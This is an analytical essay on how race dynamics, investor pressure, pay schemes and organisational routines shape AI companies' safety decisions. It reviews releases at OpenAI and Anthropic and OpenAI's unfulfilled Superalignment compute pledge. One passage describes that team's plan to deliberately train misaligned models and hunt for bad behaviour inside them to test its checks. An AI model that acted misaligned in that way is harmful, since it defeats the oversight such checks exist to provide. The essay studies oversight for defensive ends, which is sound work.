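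Someone who forecasts that "race dynamics" will make a company hurry therefore has to specify which kind of race they mean. If a company publishes alarming test results, its rivals should slow down under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, provided the risk is high enough. Under the assumptions of *Strategic Preemption*, the results should have no such effect.

A financial agreement can make a race safer without making any company more responsible. Bova and colleagues added a windfall clause to the 2013 model, under which the winner gives a share τ of its profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, because the winner keeps less. If companies regard a donation as w times as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τw). In the earlier example, if the winner gives away half its profits and w is 0.2, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises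 from 0.4 to 0.72. The clause would be hard to enforce, because the winner might be powerful enough to ignore it.

### When caution pays

Drug companies also gain from launching early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost when their products do harm. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expected the same pressures to affect AI companies, but more weakly.

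Customers reward safety if they can tell which products are safe. Few people can judge a complex AI model, just as few passengers can judge the software that flies their plane, and the company itself may be overconfident. An unsafe product may also harm people other than the customer. If a court buys a biased program for deciding who stays in jail before trial, the accused are harmed. Liability can make a company pay for such harm, but only up to what it can afford, so a trillion-dollar disaster would cost it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. Regulation can fill some of these gaps if regulators understand the technology and companies can't easily move elsewhere.

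This reasoning predicts that a company will quickly fix faults that annoy paying customers, do less about harm to outsiders, and do least about harm that is rare, delayed or too large to pay for. Catastrophic risk from AI has all of those features.

Askell and colleagues also worked out when companies will be careful together. Suppose a company gets 8 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if it alone is careful, 10 if it alone hurries, and 3 if both hurry. Let p be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful pays only if

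8p + 0 × (1 − p) > 10p + 3(1 − p),

which is never true, so both companies hurry and get 3 when they could have had 8. Now suppose a fine reduces the payoff for hurrying alone from 10 to 5. Caution then pays if the company thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. If the company also comes to believe that mutual hurry would be worth only 1, because a disaster would hurt everyone, 25 per cent is enough. (The payoffs are invented.)

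Trust therefore matters as much as punishment, and a company can increase it by letting others check what it does. Askell and colleagues contrast two self-regulation schemes, the American nuclear industry's inspection body and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme more highly, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

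All this assumes that being first is very valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also don't believe that companies care only about profit. They assume it to study a bad case, and warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

### Money

In 2024 some critics argued that the cost of building frontier models determines how every leading company will behave. They argued that only large technology companies and very big investors can pay for the computing power, and that these backers will not spend billions of dollars on a company that might withhold its model for altruistic reasons. If a company did withhold its model, its backers could move their money and computing power to a rival, and many of its researchers would follow. A company whose founders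 cared only about safety would therefore have to act as if it cared only about profit, or it would fall behind and another company would take its place.

Critics who start from incentives argued that a company would keep an unusual legal structure or a published safety policy only until it cost serious money. They cited the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023, and forecast that companies would discard their Responsible Scaling Policies once these became inconvenient.

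They also advised governments to treat AI companies' policy proposals like lobbying from any other industry. They said people who care about safety should think twice before joining a company's policy team, because a company would not keep funding proposals that could hurt it, and that such people could do more good in government or independent research. They wanted campaigners to put less effort into safety frameworks and more into legislation. They thought even turning a company's framework into law would be a poor substitute, since the debate would then start from measures the company had chosen for itself.

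The critics made an exception for technical safety research. Customers want AI that is reliable and follows instructions, so companies have commercial reasons to pay for some of this work. This exception makes the critics' argument much less bleak than the slogan that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a company that needs investors will maximise profit. A company has to satisfy its investors well enough to raise its next round of money, which may leave it a good deal of freedom, especially when investors are competing to get in. The most profitable choice also depends on the period over which profit is measured. A shareholder who plans to keep the shares for ten years should worry about a scandal that someone selling next spring can ignore. An analyst therefore can't predict whether a company will delay a risky release just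 from knowing that it will maximise profit.

People who reason from financial incentives can disagree about the same company. Linch, the commenter on AI Lab Watch, counted Google's other revenue in Google DeepMind's favour, whereas the critics saw the laboratory's absorption into Google as a loss of independence. Both may be right, since Google's revenue makes it easier to delay a launch and the absorption gives Google's executives more power to insist on one.

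### Careers and measurement

How carefully an engineer checks a model depends more on her own pay, career prospects and colleagues than on investors. Economists have a well-developed theory of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) try to explain why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good communication. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, even gave her students the test answers.

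In the simplest version of the theory, a worker divides her time between two equally tiring tasks, one that her employer can measure and one that it can't. If the employer pays for measured results, only the measured task earns her money, so she spends all her time on it. The employer can make the two tasks equally attractive only by not paying for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom compared pay schemes made up of a fixed sum and a rate for measured results. They proved that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best rate is zero.

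The proof assumes that workers enjoy their jobs up to a point and will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Suppose a salaried engineer works 40 hours a week and, at her manager's request, spends 30 of them building features and 10 looking for rare failures. The company then introduces a bonus for every feature. She now works 50 hours and spends them all on features, so the company gains 20 hours of feature-building a week but loses the 10 hours she spent looking for rare failures.

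In an AI company, launches, revenue, users and benchmark scores are easy to count, but prevented disasters are not. A researcher who improves a model's coding can show the new score the same day, while one who makes future models less likely to deceive people may have nothing conclusive to show for years, so her reputation depends on whether her colleagues think the work looks useful. The theory predicts that when a company starts rewarding safety work by results, its staff will move towards tests that produce a number, including less important ones.

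The same theory suggests how a company that wanted both kinds of work would organise itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another, and tie the first worker's pay more closely to results. A separate safety team on flat pay, with no launch targets, roughly fits this design. But they assume that the employer wants the hard-to-measure work done, and executives whose own rewards depend on launches can easily ignore a separate team.

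Company shares complicate this. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food franchisees with managers of restaurants that the chain owns. Franchisees pay the chain at most 10 per cent of sales, while the managers typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee also benefits from the restaurant's long-term value, and so has a reason not to ruin it to raise this month's sales. By the same logic, shares should make AI staff care more about their company's future than a bonus for each launch would.

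That protection has limits. A share price reflects harm the company will have to pay for, but mostly leaves out harm to everyone else. Staff who can sell their shares soon have less reason to think about the long term, and those who would lose shares by resigning have a reason to stay and keep quiet.

A company's views can change without any employee changing their mind, because people choose where to work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 out of 100 employees would favour delaying a risky model. Each year a quarter of them leave in frustration, compared with a tenth of their colleagues, and only a fifth of new recruits would favour a delay. After three years, about 24 of the 100 would favour one. An analyst who still relied on the founding staff's views would by then misjudge the current staff. Selection can also favour caution, as Amodei's recruiting plan shows, if people who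 care about safety are valuable and willing to go elsewhere.

### Routines and factions

Thousands of people contribute to what a large company does, and many of them follow procedures that someone else wrote. The race model treats the company as a single person weighing the odds. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Allison (1968) showed how much this simplification can matter by explaining the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 in three ways.

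The rational policy model describes the government as one person with a goal. In this model, the blockade was a sensible middle course between doing nothing about the Soviet missiles and attacking them, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

In the organisational process model, the government is a collection of organisations following their routines. Political leaders were interested in a small air strike on the missile sites, but the Air Force had classified the missiles as "mobile" and said that only a much larger attack would be enough. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days, so they reclassified the missiles as "movable" and the small strike became an option.

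In the bureaucratic politics model, the outcome comes from bargaining between officials who notice different problems because they have different jobs. Allison quotes the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". The bargaining may produce a result that none of the officials would have chosen.

Magma and the teams in the race model both fit the rational policy model. The two analyses disagree about what a company wants, but both assume that it acts like a single person. An analyst who explains a company's behavior by its routines and internal bargaining doubts that assumption, and can expect the company to behave carelessly even if its chief executive is careful.

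Because organisations follow routines, Allison thought the best guide to what one will do tomorrow is what it is doing today, with dramatic change only after a major crisis. In his account of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy received repeated warnings but followed the same routine on 7 December as it had the day before. An AI company that gave its safety testers two weeks before the last launch will probably give them about two weeks before the next, even if the next model is much more dangerous. If it has never stopped a training run, its staff may not know who has the authority to stop one.

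Factions within a company lead to compromises. Suppose the head of safety wants to delay a model by two months, the head of sales has promised it to a large customer, and the head of research needs the computers for the next model. The company might release the model on time, but only to a few customers and with one feature switched off. A company that aimed only to reduce catastrophic risk would not choose this, nor would one that aimed only to make the most money. A forecaster who knew which of the three usually wins arguments might still have predicted it.

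A company's history can influence which dangers it works on. Organisations keep programmes going after they stop being worthwhile, because people's jobs depend on them, and they look for new dangers similar to the ones they already know. A company whose early staff worried about biological weapons will probably keep testing for them thoroughly, whether or not they remain the greatest danger.

Allison's models have serious weaknesses as a basis for forecasting. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) found it hard to tell what the models assume, and thought many of Allison's hypotheses followed only loosely from those assumptions. The organisational process and bureaucratic politics models overlap so much that both could describe imperfectly rational people with conflicting goals. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review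 of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, Bernstein thought the revision left some of the conceptual problems unsolved.

Bendor and Hammond recommend stating how many people are deciding, whether they share a goal, how rational they are and how much they know. Doing so reveals that everyone at a company could want the same thing and still fail, because the team that found a problem did not know who needed to hear about it. Talk of factions tends to hide this possibility. An analyst who attributes every safety failure to greed will misread such a case and probably recommend the wrong remedy.

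### Making forecasts that can fail

Critics in 2024 noted that Meta had published no safety framework and did not seem to have suffered for it, which they took as evidence that public pressure was weak. They also explained that a company that cared only about profit might still publish one, because it could calm regulators and shape the debate. Meta has since published a framework. The critics' account fits Meta's behaviour both before and after, so that behaviour is only weak evidence for the account.

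The objection that incentive explanations cannot be proved wrong applies to this sort of reasoning, but not to the race model, in which a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 must choose a safety level of exactly 0.4. However, nobody can measure enmity. If an analyst infers it from how carefully a company behaved and then uses it to explain that behaviour, the formula only makes the explanation look precise.

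Sincere belief complicates the incentive model. Some leaders of AI companies may sincerely believe that the world will be safer if their company wins. An incentive analyst can point out that this belief is convenient, and that someone who doubted it would be less likely to start such a company or stay there. But the belief still affects what leaders do, wherever it came from. A sincere believer might keep competing at a loss, or turn down a profitable deal that helped a careless rival, when a leader who wanted only money would not.

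Sincerity does not necessarily make a race safer. Two companies that care only about money, and expect the runner-up to do well in a large market, might have an enmity of 0.2, while two whose leaders each think the other's victory would ruin the future might have an enmity close to 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain complete safety in the commercial race, but a safety level of only about 0.2 in the race between believers. Sharing profits would reduce the enmity between the commercial rivals, but the believers would need evidence that they could trust each other with the result. Askell and colleagues cite a promise of this kind from 2018, when OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Keeping that promise would be strong evidence against a purely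 commercial account of the company.

A usable incentive forecast specifies, before the event, which pressure will dominate and what outcome would count against the forecast. The examples below are only illustrations, but an outsider could check most of them.

| Pressure expected to dominate | Forecast | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The company releases its next model within 30 days of a rival's comparable launch | It waits longer, although no government has intervened and no customer has come to harm |
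| Investors | In the year before it raises money, the company keeps every product that brings in more than 5 per cent of revenue | It withdraws one because of a danger to people who are not customers |
| Careers and measurement | The next system card reports every promised test that produces a standard score, and omits at least one that doesn't | It reports all the promised tests |
| Routine | Safety testing takes about as long as it did for the previous model | Testing takes twice as long, with no scandal or change of leadership beforehand |

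The pressures often conflict. Suppose a rival launches a strong model two weeks after a public scandal, so competition favours a quick release and reputation favours waiting. A forecaster might give competition a 70 per cent chance of dominating. The company has a 90 per cent chance of releasing on time if competition dominates and a 20 per cent chance if reputation does. The forecast probability of an on-time release is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

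If the company delays, the forecaster can't just say that reputation mattered more this time, because the forecast gave a delay only a 30 per cent chance. One delay would be weak evidence of a mistake. If companies delayed in three out of four similar cases, the forecaster would have good reason to think that 70 per cent was too high, and to write down a lower number before the next case.

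## Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2019 to 2025

Release decisions are easy to check, because outsiders can see when a company launched a model and what its rivals were selling at the time. Within a week of OpenAI's founding in December 2015, people began to predict how it would handle releases.

### Two early warnings

Sam Altman, then co-chair of OpenAI, promised that all of its work would be available to everyone. He said that because OpenAI was not a for-profit company like Google, it could focus on what was best for humanity.

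Scott Alexander thought this openness was dangerous. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, he imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster, so people had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he discovers, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, and the most careless person in the world then sets the pace. Alexander granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He had heard from people in the field that competition was increasing, and he doubted that a careful team could keep up.

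The post soon reached OpenAI's founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, replied on 2 January 2016 in an email that the site Internal Tech Emails has republished. He accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being he favoured sharing everything, because it helped with recruitment. Anyone who had read that email could have predicted that Altman's promise would not last.

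The second warning, Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), was about competition. Most people then regarded DeepMind as the leading AI laboratory. With a comfortable lead, it could have stopped to check its work before doing something dangerous. Now that OpenAI was a credible competitor, DeepMind would have less room for caution, even if both laboratories meant well. The 2013 race model has the same logic. However, Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything highly relevant to superintelligence. In that case, the main harm would be that OpenAI drew money, talent and attention away from long-term safety research.

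| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Careless developers will build on whatever OpenAI publishes (Alexander) | Largely untested, because OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its best models |
| Competition for speed will crowd out caution (Alexander) | Largely true after ChatGPT |
| OpenAI will push DeepMind into a race (Hoffman) | True, but it took until ChatGPT: Google then merged its two AI laboratories and built Gemini |
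| Sharing results will create other close competitors (Hoffman) | Partly true: OpenAI's papers spread its methods, but its closest new competitor came from its own staff, who left to found Anthropic |
| OpenAI is probably not working on anything highly relevant to superintelligence (Hoffman) | Probably false, since its language models led to today's most capable AI systems |

Hoffman's claim about safety funding is hard to assess because nobody knows how much money the field would have attracted without OpenAI. Both writers were right about the direction of events, and early enough to deserve credit. But neither predicted a particular release, and a forecaster in 2019 could not have used either post to predict when OpenAI would hold something back.

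### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI released a smaller version with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 8 per cent of the full size. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model.

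OpenAI followed with a 345-million-parameter version in May, partly because it believed many others could already train a similar model. It released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November. Other groups had published larger models by then, but according to *GPT-2* (2019), OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

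A responsible developer facing an unfamiliar danger might well have done the same. An incentive analyst had little reason to expect anything else, because OpenAI had no product to sell and no customers to lose, and a model too dangerous to release attracts attention. OpenAI could still use the model to raise money while withholding it from the public. The journalist Karen Hao reports that in April 2019 OpenAI staff showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, which swayed him just enough for Microsoft's $1 billion investment to go ahead.

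The release of GPT-2 therefore gives little evidence for choosing between the two models, and the same is true of GPT-3. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights private, which ended Altman's promise of 2015. By then the company had both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy.

### The first Claude and ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in Time. He held it back for more safety testing because he did not want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

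Anthropic's explanation for delaying Claude has changed in emphasis over the years. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that same month, said that the company had chosen to use the first Claude for safety research, and had begun to deploy it now that the gap between Claude and publicly available models was smaller. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the delay was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". By February 2026 he was more definite, saying in a podcast interview reported by NDTV that Anthropic had feared an arms race, that it had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting, and that the world had probably gained a few months.

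All three accounts date from after ChatGPT's release, so hindsight may have shaped them, but nobody seriously disputes that Anthropic had a marketable chatbot and did not sell it. Of the release decisions, this is the best evidence for the responsible-developer model, because a young company had an obvious reason to launch a product better than any the public had seen.

However, the sacrifice looked smaller at the time than it does now. Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but in the summer of 2022 nobody knew that a chatbot would be worth so much. Amodei told Fortune that when the founders started the company, they had no idea how it would make money. Some of its first funding came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic risk from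 AI seriously early on, and they were probably more patient than ordinary investors.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", with the stated purpose of collecting user feedback and learning about the system's strengths and weaknesses. A year later, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders had then told staff to launch one within weeks, using a model they already had. If that is right, Claude helped start the race even though Anthropic had kept it off the market. Rivals could react to what they thought Anthropic had, but could not see that it was waiting. This episode fits Fudenberg and Koh's race model well, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

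A responsible developer could have defended the launch of ChatGPT. Software developers could already pay to use very similar models, so a chat window added little direct danger, and millions of users find faults that a small team of testers will miss. Amodei had the better objection, that a popular chatbot would make other AI companies hurry. OpenAI's staff do not seem to have expected ChatGPT to be popular. The Atlantic reported that some of them bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days.

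The incentive model correctly implies that OpenAI would rush to launch before a rival. But the size of the response to ChatGPT surprised supporters of both models. The response led Google to declare a "code red" and changed the incentives for every later release. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT also alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years. A more cautious OpenAI would have delayed that benefit.

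### Claude 3 and the frontier assurance

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3. The largest version, Opus, "sets a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding", according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* (2024). Several people were dismayed because they believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning the best capabilities any company had made available.

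Moskovitz was one of them. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from later that year, Amodei had given him the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". In the discussion under *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a similar conversation with Amodei from late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In Gwern's account, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for another company to move first. Gwern wrote this after Moskovitz's account became public, so the two recollections are not fully independent.

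Anthropic never published anything so definite. Its *Core views* said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. In a March 2022 podcast interview, Amodei had said the company should not race ahead or stir up excitement about giant models, but do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 limited the company's growth to what its safety measures could support, and contained no promise to stay behind competitors.

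But in a fundraising document that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern argued that this was compatible with the assurance, since a company can train the best model and keep it off the market. Other commenters doubted that anyone would invest billions of dollars in a company that planned to sell only products no better than its main competitor's.

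Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the company had said. In April 2024, in the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, one employee wrote that he had talked regularly with senior colleagues before joining and had never heard of such a promise. He said people at the company had talked about being careful with releases, but "these were not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy". He attributed the confusion to honest miscommunication and to remarks changing as people repeated them. Another participant replied that a different employee had confidently described the belief as widespread in 2022. The first employee thought this misrepresented what his colleague had said.

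Amodei probably told Moskovitz and Gwern something close to what they remember. It is much less clear whether he meant it as a promise or as a description of current plans. Either way, Anthropic benefited from the impression, because people who worried about racing were more willing to fund it and work there. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* criticized Anthropic for still not clarifying the matter months after the confusion began.

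The releases up to this point are also ambiguous. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were weaker than the best OpenAI models, either because Anthropic chose to release second-best models or because it had nothing better. Claude 3 was a less clear break than it first looked. Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, observed that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4's scores in the year since its release. However, *Anthropic release Claude 3* pointed out that most of the comparisons were with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on every benchmark where both had results, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4. One commenter tested both models on 267 word puzzles and reported scores of 31.0 for GPT-4 Turbo and 27.3 for Opus.

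Anthropic may therefore have technically kept its assurance, but its advertising is harder to reconcile with it. The launch announcement described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". A company trying to calm a race would have had good reason to play down a model that roughly matched its rival's, especially after its chief executive had warned against hype. By Anthropic's own account, its later models have regularly advanced the frontier, so any policy against doing so that it had in 2022 is no longer in force.

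The responsible-developer model has one plausible defence of the release of Claude 3. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that if OpenAI alone had the best product, it would attract most of the investment, whereas several comparable companies would have to share it. This argument holds only if total investment is roughly fixed. If close competition attracts more investment in AI, a strong new competitor speeds up development at every company.

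Some people said afterwards that they had expected Anthropic to break its promise. One commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* found it wholly implausible that a commercial business of that size, with so much outside money behind it, would keep such a promise. Another had "strongly expected" Anthropic to break it. These claims are retrodictions unless someone can produce an earlier document. Matuschak's notes on the *Core views*, in *Anthropic*, come closer to a prediction. He complained that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". However, the notes are undated and contain no prediction about any particular release.

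### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

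In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its own staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in March 2023, and one person who took part said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said it needed less time because it had automated many of its tests.

Shorter testing is partly defensible, because automated tests are faster and a model only slightly more capable than the last one may need less checking. GPT-4o was cheaper and faster than its predecessor and better with speech, but not much better at reasoning. A responsible developer could therefore have shortened the tests. It would not have set the launch date first and fitted the tests around it, because a bad result would then come too late to change anything without great embarrassment. Outsiders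 had trouble judging the quality of the tests because some system cards came late or not at all.

Competition explains the shorter tests better than OpenAI's past practice does. An analyst who expected the company to follow its routines would have wrongly predicted another long round of testing after GPT-4. The financial pressure was also easy to see by then, because OpenAI had paying customers and several rivals close behind.

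### Why the same company waits and then hurries

Anthropic held back a chatbot in 2022 and advertised one as the best in the world less than two years later, under the same chief executive. OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months but tested GPT-4o for about a week. Both companies' circumstances changed a great deal between these decisions.

| Decision | Competition | Revenue at stake | Investors |
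|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Others could copy it, but nobody was selling one | None | Donors, with Microsoft considering an investment |
| First Claude, 2022 | A few companies could see what was possible, but none had launched | None yet | A small group, some of them worried about AI risk |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Rumours of a rival chatbot | Little, as far as anyone knew | Microsoft |
| Claude 3, 2024 | OpenAI and Google both sold strong models | A growing business | More than $7 billion raised, including from Amazon and Google |
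| GPT-4o, 2024 | Anthropic and Google had caught up | The company's main products | Microsoft and others, with much more money needed |

Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic could release its own chatbot once "someone else did", because the race had then already started. This is sound reasoning for a responsible developer, because a delay prevents much less harm when a similar product is already on sale. But every company except the first can reason this way, so the industry waits only as long as its least patient member does. In practice that developer set the pace by launching first, whereas Alexander had feared that the most careless developer would set it by downloading other people's work.

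Anthropic had no sales to lose by delaying a release in the summer of 2022, but revenue later made delays more expensive. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $16 billion every three months. Delaying a new model by three months would cost much less than $16 billion, since customers would keep paying for the old ones, but even a tenth of that amount would be more than $1.5 billion.

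Investors matter most when a company needs its next round of funding to keep competing. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models to cost about $1 billion each in 2024, and if the trend continued, the next generation would cost something like $10 billion. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could pay for this out of their existing businesses. Anthropic had to raise the money from investors, and the most persuasive thing it could show them was a model that topped the benchmarks.

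### The verdict on releases

The responsible-developer model predicted one hard case well, the first Claude, but predicted poorly after ChatGPT showed how valuable a chatbot was. People who relied on it expected Anthropic to keep releasing second-best models, but were proved wrong within about 17 months of Gwern's conversation with Amodei. The model is still useful for predicting what a company will do when it is ahead and has little to lose by waiting.

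The incentive model predicts releases from November 2022 onwards better than the responsible-developer model. It correctly predicts the rush to launch ChatGPT, the marketing of Claude 3 and the shorter tests, and warnings from 2015 and 2017 show that people could foresee the competitive pressure. It clearly fails to predict that Anthropic would hold back the first Claude, which a company that cared only about winning would probably have released. Nor could anyone reliably use it to tell how much money was at stake until a million people had signed up for ChatGPT.

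## OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more intelligent than any human. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. A safety research team needs computing power every quarter for as long as it exists, so OpenAI was committing to a continuing expense, whereas delaying a release loses a company some sales once.

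The research plan needed a lot of computing power. The team wanted to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a huge scale to do the remaining research. To check that this AI was trustworthy, the researchers would search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. They would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to see whether their checks caught them. OpenAI kept its work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT separate from the new team.

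### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips. "Secured to date" seems to limit the promise to what OpenAI already had, or had contracted for, in July 2023. But some readers took "over the next four years" to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would have until 2027, and the South China Morning Post reported that the project would use a fifth of the company's computing power.

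OpenAI also didn't say when the team would get the computing power it had been promised. In Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a person familiar with the team's work said that nobody had told the researchers whether to expect 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of the rest in the fourth year.

These readings differ greatly. To use invented figures, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supply 100 units of computing a year, and its total supply doubles every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year.

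| Reading of the pledge | Units in year 1 | Units in year 4 | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has each year | 20 | 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 supply each year | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 supply each year | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the July 2023 supply for three years, then 14% | 2 | 14 | 1.3% |

Under the most generous reading, the researchers would get fifteen times as much computing power as under either of the last two. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work towards the 20 per cent.

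At the time, people paid more attention to the number than to the wording. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Some people who worried about AI took the pledge as strong evidence of sincerity because it seemed more than a company would spend on appearances. That reasoning works for money already spent, but in July 2023 OpenAI had only announced the pledge.

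### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its share came out of the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When the researchers asked for extra chips between reviews, executives routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

TheZvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a 2026 magazine investigation in which four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share of the company's computing power at 1 to 2 per cent. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

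Even if OpenAI's supply of computing power had doubled since July 2023, 2 per cent of the new total would have been only 4 per cent of the old one, less than the 5 per cent a year the team should have had. These figures fit only the reading that left most of the computing power until the fourth year, and OpenAI broke up the team two years before that year began.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

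Both accounts could be right. OpenAI apparently never built the 20 per cent into its quarterly budget, so the team had to argue for its share each time, and it argued less successfully without Sutskever. Allison's models of organisational routine and internal bargaining both fit this well. According to the investigation that TheZvi quotes, Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, it is hard to describe OpenAI as a reasonable but rushed developer that competition forced to give up a serious plan, since at least one executive dividing up the chips had never thought the plan was serious.

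### Resignations and exit agreements

In May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

Leike publicly explained his decision, saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" until they reached a breaking point, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn's sources supported the complaint about computing power, which matters because people who resign in anger can exaggerate. Leike had also made a similar criticism while he still worked at OpenAI, when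 he emailed board members after the release of GPT-4 that the company put products and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third.

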